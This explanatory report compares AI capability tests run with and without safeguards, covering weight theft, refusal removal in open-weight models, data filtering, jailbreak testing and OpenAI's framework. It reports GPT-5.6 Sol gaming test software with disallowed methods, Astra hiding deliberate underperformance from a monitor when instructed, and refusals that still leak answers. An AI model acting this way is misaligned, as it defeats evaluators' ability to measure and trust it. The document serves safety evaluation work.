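RAND considered Level 5 unachievable in 2024 and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts agreed closely on what the two lowest levels require, but much less on the highest ones. Some thought the Level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

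The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant danger. Level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company limits access to a few dozen people or fewer. Others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

The danger from stolen weights also depends on which copy is taken. A copy of the released model still has its refusal training, but a developer that has trained a helpful-only model for testing holds a second set of weights without the refusals. Bowen and colleagues consider theft a particularly acute risk for companies that keep such versions for research, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways attackers can get hold of a model's weights. Testing a helpful-only model is the best way to measure the danger, but the developer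 must then guard that model at least as carefully as the product.

Running a stolen model is far cheaper than training one. According to RAND, a thief needs only computing hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train.

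That estimate probably overstates what a thief could do. A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes of storage, so the thief would need a group of powerful servers and the staff to keep them running. The thief would also have to replace the developer's search tools and other software, which contribute to some capability scores. A poorly equipped thief might therefore get less capability than the pre-mitigation result indicates.

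The states most able to steal closely guarded weights could also get more from them, because they are the most likely to have the hardware and experts to retrain a model. The developer's unpublished methods would help them further. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to obtain such methods, some as simple as a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND considers the methods harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, but thinks most frontier developers might already be taking the basic precautions.

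An insider who lacks the hardware or skill to use the weights can still pass them to someone who has both, or post them online. RAND cites at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A publicly leaked model is in the same situation as an open-weight release.

Post-mitigation results almost certainly understate the danger if a model's weights are stolen. Pre-mitigation results better indicate how much harm a theft could do, but they don't show how likely a theft is. A developer needs to estimate both the harm and the likelihood to decide how much to spend on security.

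### Open weights and the gpt-oss study

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model without stealing them. The developer may still supply safeguards as separate programs, such as a content filter that runs beside the model. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) points out that users can trivially disable these, though they help prevent accidents and misuse by unsophisticated people. Safeguards inside the model are harder to separate from it, but AISI found that methods for making them resist further training could be undone in minutes with only dozens of training examples.

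Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that after an open-weight model is released, its developer often has no practical way to detect or correct misuse. Researchers had shown by 2023 that further training could remove such a model's refusals. Since then, the more useful question has been how dangerous the model is without them.

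Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it studied how dangerous an attacker could make the model by retraining it. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the study, assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker could retrain an existing model extensively but could not build one of the same quality from scratch. Acting as the attacker, the researchers removed the model's refusals, then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

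The effect of the safeguards depended heavily on the test. The released model refused the long questions about biological threats and scored zero, but the retrained model beat the human experts' score of about 20%. Readers could not have learned of this capability from the released model's score alone.

The other biology tests in the study contained mostly harmless questions, and the released model rarely refused them. It never refused in the cybersecurity tests. Further training improved its results on professional-level hacking challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. Both o3 and every version of gpt-oss failed all the exercises in simulated computer networks unless the researchers gave them hints. Several other ways of drawing out hacking skill each added at most four percentage points. Post-mitigation results on tests like these understate ability very little.

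The researchers also estimated that the model would solve about 75% of the professional challenges if the attacker could try each one 367 times. Someone searching for flaws on a private computer might well make that many attempts, but an attacker who needed to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

The retrained biology version was one percentage point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and worse on the rest. In tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that threshold either, even after OpenAI retrained it with its own methods.

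This is much stronger evidence than a refusal rate, because it estimates what an attacker could do after the refusals are gone. But Wallace and colleagues had limited training data, with no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software, and gave the model fairly simple tools. They also did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overstated gpt-oss's advance over them.

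The conclusion also applies only to one model at one time. Open-weight models have since moved closer to the best closed ones. AISI found in mid-2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned against judging each release only by how much it adds to what is already available. A series of small steps could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single release looking important.

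### Knowledge left out of the training data

Data filtering is a safeguard that stays in place when someone copies the weights, and it does not depend on the model refusing requests. A jailbreak can't extract a fact the model never learned. It remains unclear how easily someone with the weights can put the knowledge back.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). For some, they first removed training documents that contained terms associated with biological threats. Their strictest filter removed between 8% and 9% of the documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the WMDP biology questions that gave them no answer options to compare, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

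The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood much more of this retraining than models whose safeguards had been added in later training, more than ten times as much by the researchers' estimate.

They do not claim this is enough. An attacker who can run 100 steps of training can probably run many thousands more at little extra cost. Good data may be harder to get. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they cover fairly harmless substitutes for truly dangerous knowledge. Filtering may therefore work best where the missing material is scarce or takes an expert to assemble.

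Filtering training data works poorly when the attacker can simply give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer to each. Adding circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to use the passages, but no combination of defences survived both retraining and supplied text. The researchers note that a person who can find the right text may not need much help from the model. That is a fair point for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires someone to combine many documents and fix mistakes.

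Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of harm. Specialised knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. Rude or toxic language is spread throughout the training data, and other researchers found that filtering it out sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

The gpt-oss results look less favourable, since halving several biology datasets had no clear effect on the model's scores. The two findings are compatible, because halving the material on a subject still leaves plenty to learn from, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of it. The models also differ greatly in size (the larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters), and a filter that worked on a small research model may not work as well on a frontier model.

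The newest evidence comes from specialised biological models, which are trained on protein or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but might not withstand fine-tuning. Scale Labs had developed a test for this problem, BioRiskEval, and found that models could sometimes quickly regain the excluded knowledge. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such filtering slows or deters attackers but does not stop them, and warns that general-purpose AI models can now help people undo it.

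Filtering training data also complicates pre-mitigation testing, because a helpful-only model may score low even if a determined attacker could restore what the filter removed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try retraining gpt-oss on the documents that had been filtered out. For stolen or open weights, even the pre-mitigation result may therefore understate the danger, unless testers give the model relevant documents and retrain it on the material the developer left out.

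## What the two results show together that neither shows alone

A pre-mitigation result better shows what a thief would obtain, while a post-mitigation result better shows what ordinary users can get from a hosted product. In a March 2025 position paper, Bowen and colleagues argue that developers and policymakers also learn from comparing the two. They ask whether the model has dangerous capabilities without its safeguards, and whether it reliably refuses dangerous requests with them. The answers give four combinations, with different consequences for how a developer should release and protect the model.

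### Four combinations of capability and refusal

| Dangerous without safeguards? | Refuses dangerous requests? | Hosted release | Open release | Fine-tuning access | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Reliably | Probably safe | Probably safe | Low risk, unless customers' data adds the missing skill | Theft would do little harm |
| No | Unreliably | May be safe, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model relies on them | May be safe | Low risk, unless customers' data adds the missing skill | Theft would do little harm |
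| Yes | Reliably | May be safe with restrictions | Unsafe | Only behind highly reliable safeguards | Strong protection against theft |
| Yes | Unreliably | Unsafe until the safeguards improve | Unsafe | Unsafe until the safeguards improve | Strong protection against theft |

Bowen and colleagues discuss fine-tuning and theft mainly for capable models that refuse reliably. The other entries in those two columns follow from their reasoning.

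Either result can mislead a developer who has only that one. If a model shows little dangerous capability without safeguards, the developer may decide that the safeguards don't need testing, so nobody learns whether they work until a more capable model needs them. A high score rules out publishing the weights, but it does not settle whether a hosted product could be safe. A developer who has only the result with safeguards may be reassured by consistent refusals even if a jailbreak would unlock a great deal of dangerous help, or alarmed by frequent compliance even if the model's answers would be useless to an attacker.

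The comparison matters most for hosted release. Decisions about open release and protection against theft depend almost entirely on capability, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals. For a hosted product, the decision depends on both what the model can do and how often it complies with dangerous requests, so two models that match on only one of these can warrant opposite decisions.

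A high refusal rate does not justify releasing a capable model if the testers made only plain requests. Bowen and colleagues therefore want developers to test separately how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning. A model that refuses every plain request but complies after an easy jailbreak belongs with the models that refuse unreliably.

### An experiment on four models from 2024

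To show how the comparison could work, Bowen and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they substituted WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the WMDP benchmark, for a capability test. Its roughly 400 multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that could contribute to a chemical weapon but look harmless enough that the models almost never refused them. A safeguarded model's accuracy therefore gives a lower bound on what it knows.

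To measure compliance, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the multiple-choice questions as open-ended requests an attacker might make. They kept the 39 requests that Llama Guard, Meta's screening program, classified as unsafe. They then used StrongREJECT, the automatic marking method, to determine whether each model had complied.

The researchers first supposed that accuracy above 60% was unacceptable, then tried a limit of 80%. They treated compliance above 20% as too high.

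| Model | WMDP-Chem accuracy | Dangerous requests answered | Verdict with a 60% limit | Verdict with an 80% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% | No release until the safeguards improve | Release possible; improve the safeguards for future models |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Hosted release possible; guard the weights | Release possible, perhaps even with open weights |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Release possible, perhaps even with open weights | The same |
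| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Release possible, perhaps even with open weights | The same |

The results for o1 best illustrate why both tests are needed. o1 looks like GPT-4o on the capability test and like Claude and Gemini on the compliance test. Taken together, and with a 60% limit, the results show that it needs different treatment from all three. OpenAI could offer it as a hosted product but would have to protect the weights from theft.

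The verdicts also depend heavily on the accuracy limit. Raising it from 60% to 80% changes o1 from a model whose theft would be dangerous to one whose weights OpenAI could perhaps publish. It also makes GPT-4o acceptable to release, though the model's high compliance remains a warning for OpenAI's later models. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the paper, calls the limits of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance arbitrary and describes the exercise as a proof of concept. Setting a real limit would require evidence of how much harm a model with a given score makes possible.

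Newer models have exceeded both accuracy limits. In tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported 84.8% accuracy on a sample of 400 WMDP questions, which may have included biology and cybersecurity as well as chemistry. If all frontier models score above the limit, the test can no longer separate them by capability, and the comparison depends entirely on their safeguards.

The compliance figures are also imprecise because there were only 39 requests. A rate of 10–15% means a model answered about 4 to 6 of them. If the requests were a random sample of dangerous chemistry questions, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 35% to 65% for GPT-4o, about 4% to 24% for a model that answered 4 requests, and about 7% to 30% for one that answered 6. GPT-4o clearly complied more often than the other three models, but the sample is too small to show that any of those three had a true rate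 below the 20% limit.

The accuracy figures are more precise, with a margin of about 5 percentage points either way. The greater problem is that they come from multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model recognises a fact. Making a chemical weapon also takes planning, materials and laboratory skill, so a high score does not show that the model would bring an attacker much closer to making one.

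Compliance is an imperfect measure of harm too, because a model can agree to help and then give a wrong answer. GPT-4o also wrote the test requests, which may have affected how often it complied with them. The experiment shows how to combine two results, but it is weak evidence about how dangerous these four models were.

### A check on open-weight models

Bowen and colleagues could not check on closed models whether a safeguarded model's multiple-choice score was a fair substitute for a pre-mitigation result, but they could compare the two directly on Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models. They fine-tuned five of these models on only 55 harmful requests paired with detailed harmful answers, which produced approximately helpful-only versions. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights instead of changing all the original ones.

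| Model | WMDP-Chem multiple-choice accuracy, before → after | Refusals of the 39 open-ended requests, before → after | Refusals on AdvBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 22% → 23% | 74% → 8% | 98% → 1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 28% → 29% | 84% → 3% | 99% → 2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 54% → 52% | 80% → 8% | 99% → 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 64% → 64% | 46% → 8% | 85% → 6% |
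| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 66% → 66% | 64% → 21% | 69% → 5% |

AdvBench is a widely used set of harmful requests. Refusals fell sharply on both sets, while multiple-choice accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points. These results support the substitute used in the main experiment, at least for knowledge that a multiple-choice test can measure.

The pattern was less clear in the open-ended answers. Accuracy fell in the three smaller models, even though removing the refusals should have revealed more correct answers. It stayed at 15% in Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and rose from 15% to 23% in Llama 3.3, a gain of about three correct answers on 39 questions.

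The grading probably explains part of this. The 3-billion-parameter model apparently refused 84% of the requests and answered 18% correctly. These add up to more than 100%, so Bowen and colleagues trust the multiple-choice scores more. Still, a model that starts answering dangerous questions does not necessarily answer them well, so a developer should measure both the fall in refusals and the quality of the answers.

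### SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In early 2025, outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards in place, probably because developers rarely gave them anything else. That has begun to change, and SecureBio now asks developers for two versions of a model, one close to the version they will release and one without filters or safety training, so that it can measure what the model can do if someone bypasses the safeguards.

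OpenAI provided two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to a limited group in June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a "launch candidate", which represented the model OpenAI planned to release, and a "railfree", or helpful-only, version of the same checkpoint. OpenAI switched off the biology classifiers for both, leaving refusal training as the launch candidate's only safeguard. After the limited release, SecureBio separately tested the product's safeguards. Together, the tests covered the model with no safeguards, with refusal training alone, and as the protected product.

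| Test | What it measures | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology and troubleshooting | 53.5% in the strongest configuration |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 60.0% in the strongest configuration |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work on pathogens of special concern | 68.4% in the strongest configuration |
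| World-Class Bio | Knowledge that only a few specialists have | 68.3% in the strongest configuration |
| ReproBAIT | Rebuilding biological AI tools from published papers | Railfree version recovered 85% of the original tools' performance |
| ABLE | Designing a protein with specialised AI tools | Best result on every task it attempted; refused the highest-level planning |
| Advanced Screening Evasion | Getting genetic sequences past the checks of companies that make DNA | Railfree version set a record; launch candidate refused |
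| BioTIER | Refusing high-risk questions while answering harmless ones | After release, refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones correctly |

For the four knowledge tests, OpenAI reports only the score from the model's strongest configuration, not a pair of scores. The two scores might not have differed much anyway. When SecureBio tested the previous model, GPT-5.5, with its refusal training in place and its filters off, it saw no refusals on the virology or molecular biology tests. But GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the pathogen test, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of it, so readers can't assume that a knowledge test is free of refusals.

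ReproBAIT may offer one close comparison. SecureBio's summary gives GPT-5.6 Sol an average of 82%, and OpenAI reports 85% for the railfree version. If the 82% is for the launch candidate, as it appears to be, the refusal training made little difference to the score. That would make sense, since rebuilding a published research tool rarely looks like an attack.

The screening test gives the strongest reason to compare the two results. Companies that make DNA to order check each sequence against known dangers, and the test asks a model to design sequences that get past these checks. The launch candidate refused outright, but the railfree version got past a commercial screening program on the large majority of attempts. OpenAI later reported the railfree version's score as 0.726.

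With both results, a developer can see that the weights need protection and that the refusal training is an important safeguard. The score probably overstates the practical danger, because the method was already known and SecureBio judged it inconvenient for an attacker to carry out.

GPT-5.6 Sol completely refused one dangerous task, but it refused only 66% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts and answered the rest. The best models, which combine refusal training with classifiers, refuse over 90% of those prompts. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals count as reliable therefore depends on which requests the tester chooses.

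In OpenAI's own test, its monitoring system did better, flagging 94.8% of high-risk biology cases. OpenAI and SecureBio each wrote their own test sets, and part of the difference may come from disagreement about which requests a model should refuse. BioTIER's prompts are also separate from the capability tests, so the 66% does not measure how much of the railfree version's ability an ordinary user could reach.

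SecureBio's biologists also questioned the railfree version by hand and found that it could give experts meaningful help with work that has both peaceful and harmful uses, but that it still needed human judgement. Their assessment matters because a benchmark score alone cannot show whether a model would be useful over a long project.

#### What the railfree version added

Refusals can keep an evaluator from measuring a model's capabilities if it has no helpful-only version, as SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows. The model refused so many of the protein-design tasks in ABLE that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. Refusals also kept two of the experts who questioned the model by hand from assessing its knowledge of their own specialities.

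Some refusals also failed to withhold the answer. The model would decline a dangerous design task, suggest a harmless alternative, and then recommend tools or steps that would have solved the original task. On ABLE's planning task, it made a refusal statement in every run and still earned marks. On a screening-evasion task, it fully or partly refused 23% of the time but usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway.

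A refusal rate can therefore overstate how well a model is protected, even while refusals make its ability harder to measure. Evaluators need to score the content of a refusal as they would any other answer. SecureBio's usual correction excludes every run with a refusal statement, including those that went on to score points, so it does not capture the information leaked in those runs.

SecureBio tested Astra in a similar way later in 2026, using an ordinary pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two safeguarded configurations. According to OpenAI, the helpful-only version scored 0.728 on the screening test, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.726. It also produced the first response to earn full credit for both the strategy and the result, although SecureBio doubted that the approach would be practical.

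Astra's knowledge scores came from the ordinary pre-release version and exclude the questions it refused. On World-Class Bio, Astra scored 61.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6%, but part of that gap may be due to differences in which questions the two models refused.

### METR and the UK AI Security Institute

Evaluators who receive both versions do not always publish a result for each. METR (2026) also received the final and railfree versions of GPT-5.6 Sol when measuring the model's time horizon, but published no separate scores for them. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time.

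For that test, cheating caused more trouble than refusals. Removing a model's safeguards does not help much if testers cannot tell whether it has done the task. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited faults in the test software or used methods the task did not allow. METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

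AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability and its safeguards with different methods. OpenAI reports that the model scored 95% on AISI's expert-level hacking challenges, up from 85% for GPT-5.5. It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor. AISI judged that the model could attack at least small, poorly defended business networks if someone gave it initial access and directed it to attack.

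In its safeguard tests, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing attack programs. AISI's testers could see the monitoring system's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, so an outside attacker would probably need longer. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

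The jailbreak tests show that a skilled attacker might find a working jailbreak, and the hacking tests show what the model could then help that attacker do. The jailbroken model appeared to keep its abilities on public hacking benchmarks, so the model's score without safeguards is a fair estimate of the capability the attacker would get.

OpenAI measured this directly with a jailbreak of its own, found by automated search. It used CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and kept the tasks the same while changing the safeguards:

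| Condition | Success rate on CyberGym |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the original safeguards on | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after OpenAI improved the safeguards | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill, so nearly all the protection came from blocking. Without the score of 83.0%, readers could not tell whether the later failures came from the safeguards or from damage done by the jailbreak. The final result of zero applies only to this attack, and AISI's findings show that other attacks existed.

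A post-mitigation result can also go out of date before release. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI tested them. A configuration problem then prevented AISI from checking the final version. The capability result was still useful because changing the filters does not change what the underlying model can do, but the safeguard result applied only to an earlier version.

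### Whether one sound argument is enough

The main objection to requiring both results draws on the idea of a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in particular circumstances. On this view, a developer needs to show convincingly either that the model lacks dangerous capabilities even without safeguards or that the safeguards reliably prevent misuse, but not both. Once the developer has shown one, further testing would add work without changing the decision.

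Bowen and colleagues reply that safety tests should inform a developer's wider plans as well as its decision about one release. A developer can test a harmless model's refusals to learn whether the safeguards are ready for a more dangerous successor, and test a well-protected model's capabilities to learn how much harm the model could do if the protection failed.

For a model that clearly lacks dangerous capabilities, the objection is mostly right about the release decision. The developer can release the model even if it does not refuse reliably, because an attacker who removes the refusals gains little. The reply to the objection gives the developer a good reason to test the safeguards anyway, but it does not show that releasing the model without that test would be unsafe.

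The reply also assumes that one model's refusals are a useful guide to the next model's. OpenAI's figures give only limited support for this. On its severe biology requests, the safety score fell from 0.961 for GPT-5.4 to 0.958 for GPT-5.5, fell again for GPT-5.6 Sol, and then improved greatly for Astra. Testing an earlier model can reveal weaknesses while there is time to fix them, but the developer still has to test each new model.

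The objection is weaker when the evidence of incapability is uncertain, as it usually is near a capability threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that the testers missed a dangerous capability and a 10% chance that the safeguards would fail against a serious attacker. Either argument alone then has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both arguments are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The real chance could be higher because the same mistake can cause both errors. For example, testers who are poor at prompting may miss both the model's abilities and the jailbreaks that would unlock them.

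An argument from incapability also assumes that the model tried. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance if Astra attempted it. This makes a low capability score a less secure basis for a safety case, although the experiment does not show that Astra underperforms unprompted. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is mainly about misuse and would reveal little about a deceptive model.

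The objection fails most clearly for a developer that relies on its safeguards, because the developer has to know how dangerous the model is to decide how strong the safeguards must be. Answering a third of high-risk questions despite safeguards might be tolerable for a model that knows little biology, but not for one that can help an expert. A safety case also covers only the circumstances it describes, so one based on a hosted product's refusals doesn't cover theft of the weights.

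Requiring both results also means more developers will hold a helpful-only copy of their model that someone could steal. Bowen and colleagues think developers can manage this risk with strict security and limited access.

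## How OpenAI and Anthropic report the two results

At first, OpenAI ran many of its dangerous capability tests on two versions of each model, one with safeguards and one without, and published some of the scores together. Since April 2025, it has mainly measured capability on versions that rarely refuse, and has tested the safeguards in other ways. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during development, and in June 2026 it released one model in two configurations, with and without certain safeguards. Both companies publish more than one score, but readers often cannot find results with and without safeguards for the same test.

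### What each score decided in OpenAI's first framework

Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could deploy a model only if the risk left after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. If the risk before safeguards was scored high or above, OpenAI had to strengthen security and add more safeguards.

| Risk level | When a model reaches it without safeguards | When a model remains there with safeguards |
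|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | No further requirement | OpenAI may release the model |
| High | OpenAI must harden its security against theft, and hold back release until safeguards bring the risk down to medium | OpenAI may develop the model further but not release it |
| Critical | OpenAI must also bring the risk down to high before developing the model further, and have dependable evidence that the model will not begin critical-risk tasks without explicit instructions | OpenAI may only do work that makes the model safer |

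OpenAI gave a hypothetical example in which a newly trained model scores high for persuasion. The company protects the weights from foreign disinformation groups, the thieves most likely to want them, and adds safeguards until the post-mitigation risk falls to medium. The pre-mitigation score stays high, so the weights still need protection after release.

Hardened security could include limiting access to a short list of named people and running the model only in restricted environments. OpenAI also suggested that releasing a model only to trusted parties could count as a mitigation. A model might therefore score medium after mitigation because it is released only to carefully chosen customers or because a public product is well filtered, and readers would need to know which.

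OpenAI planned to repeat the tests before, during and after training, including whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled. Independent auditors would reproduce the results or review the methods. OpenAI called its thresholds for the risk levels speculative.

### The paired results for o1, o3-mini and deep research

For both o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group erred on the side of caution and gave the safeguarded model the same risk levels as the pre-mitigation model, so comparing the levels gave no information about the safeguards. Neither model rated above medium even without safeguards, so OpenAI could have released both without any under its own rule.

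The individual tests are more informative. The *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives several pairs of scores. OpenAI's reports on o1 and on deep research, a version of o3 built for web research, give others.

| Model | Test | Pre-mitigation | Post-mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Experts' conversations about nuclear and radiological weapons | 10 of 42 rated medium risk, the rest low | Refused all the prompts that experts had rated medium or high |
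| o3-mini | ProtocolQA, finding errors in laboratory protocols | 18% | 23% |
| o3-mini | Finding the Ebola genome online, using a web browser | 92% | 92% |
| o3-mini | Ordering synthetic DNA online, using a web browser | 92% | 0% |
| Deep research | Long questions about biological threats | Above 20% in every category | 0% on the physical steps |
| Deep research | Troubleshooting virology experiments, multiple choice | 62% | 55% |
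| Deep research | WMDP biology questions | 90% | 90% |

The scores differ most on tasks that look dangerous. The safeguarded o3-mini found the Ebola genome as often as the pre-mitigation version did, but never completed the DNA order, probably because it refused. On ProtocolQA, the safeguarded version answered about five more of the 108 questions correctly. The safeguards might seem to have no effect if a reader saw only the WMDP scores, or to work perfectly if the reader saw only the biological threat questions.

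The DNA result also depended on the testers' tools. Both versions of o3-mini scored 0% until OpenAI gave them browsing software from Ranger, a software-testing company. With the same software, the safeguarded version of o1-mini, an earlier model, completed the order 100% of the time, so a developer can't assume that one model's refusals carry over to another. OpenAI describes these figures as success rates over ten attempts, but ten pass-or-fail attempts can't produce a rate of 92%, so it must have made more attempts or calculated the rate another way.

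#### What "pre-mitigation" meant

OpenAI's description of its pre-mitigation models became stricter between December 2024 and January 2025. For o1, OpenAI wrote that these versions had different post-training from the released model and lacked its additional safety training. For o3-mini, it added that it had trained the pre-mitigation versions to be helpful and not to refuse, even when the answer would be unsafe.

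An appendix to the o1 report suggests that this difference matters. It lists how often each version avoided giving unsafe answers to requests that OpenAI's policies forbid. The pre-mitigation o1 avoided them at least 96% of the time in every category, including 98% for violent crime, while the pre-mitigation version of the earlier o1-preview avoided them 57% of the time in its worst category. The pre-mitigation o1 was therefore probably still refusing many requests. It did answer the long questions about biological threats, so its refusals may have had little effect there, but a model labeled "pre-mitigation" can still refuse requests.

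#### Where one of the two results is missing

For many tests, OpenAI's written results cover only one version of a model, either with safeguards or without. On professional-level hacking challenges, OpenAI reports that the safeguarded o1 solved 13% and the safeguarded o3-mini solved 21%, with twelve attempts at each challenge. On a test of political persuasion, it gives a figure only for the pre-mitigation o1, because the released model refused. People preferred the pre-mitigation model's messages to GPT-4o's 47.1% of the time.

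OpenAI left the pre-mitigation version of deep research out of its persuasion tests for the opposite reason. The released model did not refuse these tasks, so OpenAI took its score as the model's maximum ability. In one test, a model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another model. OpenAI notes that safety training may reduce a model's capacity for manipulation in this game. Safety training can lower a model's score even when the model doesn't refuse, so the lack of refusals is not a good reason to skip testing the pre-mitigation version.

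The effect of safeguards can be small and mixed. In the same game, the safeguarded o1 received a payment in 27% of conversations, compared with 24% for the pre-mitigation version, but collected slightly less money in total.

OpenAI states that "o1" and "o3-mini" on their own mean the safeguarded models, so readers can match most of these numbers to a version. Matching them to an exact checkpoint is harder, because OpenAI ran the o1 capability tests on a near-final checkpoint and most of the refusal tests on the model it released on December 5, 2024. It judged the changes between the two to be minor, but the refusal rates and the capability scores come from slightly different models.

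### Why OpenAI stopped relying on pairs

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, separates the assessment of capabilities from the assessment of safeguards. Capability tests determine whether a model has reached the High or Critical threshold. If it has, OpenAI assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The company dropped the earlier Low and Medium levels because they had played no practical part in its work, although Medium had been the highest level at which it could release a model.

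OpenAI wants its capability tests to measure everything a likely attacker could get out of the model. It therefore committed to testing a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals", using the model's most capable settings and the best available software for running it. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, since an attacker could do the same. The result is close to a pre-mitigation result, although OpenAI no longer uses that term.

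OpenAI stopped testing its safeguards with what it called the "flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model". It did not explain the flaw, but the earlier results suggest three problems. A score of 0% on plain requests does not show what happens when a user tries a jailbreak. Testing the model alone leaves out monitoring and account bans, which may stop an attacker later. And questions that look harmless, as in WMDP, do not trigger the safeguards, so the test cannot measure how well they work.

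OpenAI instead lists three arguments that it might make about malicious users, each with its own kind of evidence:

| Argument | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|
| Users cannot get the dangerous help | How much effort testers need to find a jailbreak; results of public contests to find one |
| Monitoring stops harmful users in time | The share of harmful conversations that monitors catch; how quickly OpenAI fixes a known jailbreak; whether testers can open many accounts unnoticed |
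| The people with access will not misuse it | Identity checks; gradual release to wider groups while watching for abuse |

This evidence is better suited to judging safeguards than a repeated capability test, but the two results no longer share a scale. A reader could directly compare o3-mini's 92% and 0% on the DNA task, but cannot subtract the share of conversations a monitor catches from a score on a virology test. To estimate how much dangerous help an attacker could still get, a reader would also need to know how often attacks succeed and how good the resulting answers are.

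The release decision now also depends on judgement. Under the first framework, a model had to score medium or lower after mitigations. Now the Safety Advisory Group considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, so its verdict on a model's safeguards could change even if the test results stayed the same. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the other developer.

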